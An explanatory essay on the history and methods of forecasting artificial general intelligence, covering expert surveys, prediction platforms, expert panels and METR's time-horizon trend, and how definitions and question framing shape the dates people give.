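In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Digital Trends' *Top 10 bad tech predictions* (2012) misdates the remark to 1956, which would put its deadline in 1976 instead of 1985. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky later said that the journalist, Brad Darrach, had misquoted him.

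These predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong. Other researchers were more cautious. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most seem to have thought human-level AI was more than forty years away.

Armstrong and Sotala examined the record more systematically. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year to which someone gave a 50 per cent probability. The results were scattered, and predictions were often fifty years apart.

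Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict AGI for the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that AGI is always about twenty years away. The predictions fit this joke better, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones placing AGI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that nothing distinguished experts' predictions from those of non-experts.

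That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning roughly an expert's unexplained judgement, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken it for a list of experts. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were therefore in both the expert and non-expert groups. Darrach, a journalist, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who helped invent a mathematical measure of intelligence, did not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

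Armstrong then divided the forecasters into four groups:

| Forecasters | Predicted 10–25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

People who work on AGI seem to expect it soonest, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. This might be because they know more, or because people who think AGI is centuries away choose to work on something else.

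The failures are also less informative than they look. By 2012, only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed, and since AGI had not arrived, all of those dates were too early. A prediction of 2150 might have been a century too late, but nobody could have known that yet. The spread of predictions is better evidence of inaccuracy, because when predictions made at about the same time are fifty years apart, most of them must be badly wrong.

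Armstrong and Sotala also have reasons, independent of the spreadsheet, to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge best when they see many similar cases and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but someone who predicts AGI for 2045 may retire before finding out whether the prediction was right. A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), studied five well-known cases and found that experts were generally overconfident.

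### The same survey, 69 years apart

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has sent surveys to everyone who published at certain leading AI conferences, rather than relying on people who chose to make predictions in books and magazines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, and the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116.

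The questions were very similar. One asked when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked when they could do the same for every *occupation*. Both included instructions to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

The survey's instructions excluded deployment, which would otherwise be the most obvious explanation for the gap between the two dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless says that the later date "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may have included deployment anyway, but if they followed the instructions, the gap makes little sense. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so a machine that was better at every task should also be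 a better surgeon.

The survey's organisers don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so only the dates for occupations should allow for events such as a world war. Also, before answering about all occupations, people answered questions about particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Picturing a difficult job may lead people to give a later date than thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

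Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. Some people gave the year by which they expected a 50 per cent chance of AGI, while others gave the chance they expected by a certain year. The second method produces later dates. If researchers had firm beliefs about when AGI would arrive, the form of the question should make less difference.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the next round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The forecast date for every task moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098. The gap between them shrank to 56 years but still has no clear explanation. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it could use 1,580. It thinks researchers at leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences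 it samples from.

The change between rounds is more informative than either date. The wording stayed much the same, so it can't easily explain why both dates moved earlier. But the researchers moved their date for tasks by five years in about fourteen months, so they probably weren't very sure of their previous estimate.

### Platforms and panels

Metaculus, a website where people forecast questions and can see how well they did, avoids vague words by listing the exact tests that a machine must pass. Its question about "weakly general AI" requires a single system to do four things:

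- pass a text-based Turing test
- score at least 90 per cent on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- do better than three-quarters of candidates on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- explore every room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game, after less than 100 hours of play

In July 2026 about 1,800 forecasters had a median date of August 2028.

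On another question, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer questions on dozens of academic subjects, and solve programming problems like those set in job interviews.

Neither set of tests is equivalent to AGI. A machine could pass all four of the weaker tests and still be unable to learn an unfamiliar job. One that could do every desk job in the country would fail the stronger set if it couldn't build the car. The outcome can also depend more on the question's rules than on what machines can do. To qualify under the weaker question, a system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, and today's language models have almost certainly seen more. Forecasters therefore have to predict partly whether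 anyone will bother to build and test a system that qualifies.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts instead. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defined AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting on other questions.

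The words "if that happened" are easy to miss. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, so her date for an even chance would be later than 2050.

These panelists are also predicting what other panelists will say. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute corrected its account of an earlier result after a critic pointed this out. On average, the experts had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to what had happened by 2030. This is different from giving rapid AI progress a 23 per cent chance, because an expert could expect 23 per cent of the panel to choose that scenario and still be certain that rapid progress would not occur.

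A panel's vote gives the question a definite answer without a test for AGI or an account of intelligence, but it only records what the panel thinks. If most of the experts mistook an impressive imitation for general intelligence, everyone who had predicted AGI for that date would count as right.

The AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting AGI soon, also runs an open survey. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the people who took the 2025 survey had a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The table puts all these forecasts together:

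| Forecasters | What machines must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker question | Pass four specific tests | 2028 |
| AI Futures Project survey | Beat people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | Pass four harder tests, one of them physical | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Beat top professionals at non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
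| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Definitions explain only some of these differences, and the choice of respondents seems to matter about as much as the question. Beating people at *every* cognitive task is a very demanding standard, but respondents to the AI Futures Project's survey expected it sooner than Metaculus forecasters expected a machine to pass four particular tests. People who choose to take a survey by that group probably expect AGI sooner than most researchers do.

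### Time horizons

A forecaster can avoid both definitions and opinions by measuring what machines do and extending the trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only a few minutes to do a task that takes a person an hour.

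METR fits a curve to each model's results. In a simplified version, if h is the model's horizon and t is the time a person needs,

chance of success = h ÷ (h + t)

A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, almost six doublings in 29 months. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Other estimates of the doubling time are somewhat longer than 89 days. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* used 4 to 4.5 months, and the UK's AI Security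 Institute found 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon that requires success 80 per cent of the time.

METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. Starting from 16 hours, simple arithmetic gives the dates when models would reach longer tasks:

| Doubling time | A month of work (167 hours) | A year of work (2,000 hours) |
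|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly cites "tentative extrapolations" in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

The starting point is less certain than the table suggests. METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few of them are long enough to challenge the best models. Suppose we estimate a model's horizon from only the ten longest tasks in a test, each of which takes a person 16 hours. The simplified formula gives a horizon of 37 hours if the model solves seven of them, 64 hours if it solves eight, and 144 hours if it solves nine. One more success, which could easily be luck, changes the estimate as much as several months of progress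 would. If the model solves all ten, the formula gives no estimate.

METR can add longer tasks, but it has to measure how long they take people. Timing a month-long task means paying a skilled person for a month, then paying several more to find out whether the first was typical. If horizons keep doubling every four months, new models may exceed the test's range before METR finishes building it.

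The trend itself could also change. AI systems might speed up AI research, in which case even the 89-day line would underestimate progress. In a pilot study described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20 per cent that, at some point in the next few years, progress like that of 2018 to 2024 would happen within two years. Superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. Companies could also run short of money, chips or suitable training data, and then the line would overestimate progress.

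### From a measured ability to AGI

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested language models on tasks closer to ordinary work. They drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's descriptions of occupations and asked experienced workers to judge how well the models did them. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If such trends continue, they expect models to complete most text-based tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

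Even this kind of forecast requires some judgement about which curve to extend. A straight line through 60 and 70 per cent would pass 100 per cent in 2029, which is impossible. Extending the odds of success instead avoids this. The odds rose from 1.5 to 2.33 in fifteen months, and if they kept growing by the same proportion, they would pass 10 to 1 by early 2030. That is a success rate of about 91 per cent, inside the range that Mertens and colleagues give. Forecasters can do this without explaining intelligence, provided they choose a sensible curve.

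But 91 per cent success on these tasks is not AGI. Mertens and colleagues included only tasks that a language model could attempt, and the forecast is for work of "minimally sufficient" quality. A job also involves deciding which tasks need doing and noticing when one has gone wrong. If a job required twenty such tasks in a row, a model with a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at each would complete all twenty only about 15 per cent of the time, unless it could catch its own mistakes.

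People who agree about measurements of AI progress can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups forecast AI's progress in 2025 about equally well, with the later group ahead by a margin small enough to be chance. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about whether good benchmark results will soon lead to much wider effects.

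A successful benchmark forecast is therefore little reason to trust the same person's date for AGI. If we would have expected the scores we saw on either Lifland's view or Erdil's, we can't use them to decide which view is right. We need questions on which Lifland and Erdil disagree, such as how soon companies will hand whole jobs over to machines. Respondents to the AI Futures Project's survey were about right on benchmarks for 2025 but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. This counts slightly against the idea that wider effects will lag far behind the scores, though revenue can also grow because customers are buying tools for their staff.

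Roitblat would say that none of these measurements shows how close we are to AGI, since a machine could keep getting better at tasks that people have already defined and never learn to work out what the problem is. If he is right, the trends could continue for years without leading to AGI. But he has not shown that the ability to frame a problem requires a single great insight. It might improve gradually, like many other abilities.

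### Wide forecasts and no forecast

Forecasters who seem very confident are often less so when they give a full range of dates, though newspapers usually report only the middle date. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is well known for expecting powerful AI within a few years. But in one set of forecasts, he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2027 and another 10 per cent that it would not arrive until after 2195. Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165.

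Even a range of 168 years rules out a good deal, so it is more informative than refusing to answer. Someone with Kokotajlo's range must think that anyone who is certain AGI will come by 2027, or certain it won't come for two centuries, is badly overconfident.

We can also work out what such a range depends on. Suppose that if current methods are enough, AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and that if it needs a new idea, the chance is 10 per cent. Someone who can't decide whether it needs a new idea should give

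0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, or 45 per cent.

If she were 90 per cent sure that AGI needs a new idea, her answer would be 17 per cent, and if she were 90 per cent sure that it doesn't, 73 per cent. Popper's argument is a good reason to keep her 10 per cent for the case where a new idea is needed low, and to spread the rest over a long period. It doesn't show how likely AGI is to need a new idea, which is mostly what people who answer 17 per cent and people who answer 73 per cent disagree about.

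Suppose an 18-year-old is deciding whether to spend the next twelve years training as a radiologist. Whether she applies or does something else, she will be acting as if she had some view of how likely machines are to do most of that job by the time she qualifies, even if she refuses to give a number on the grounds that nobody knows.
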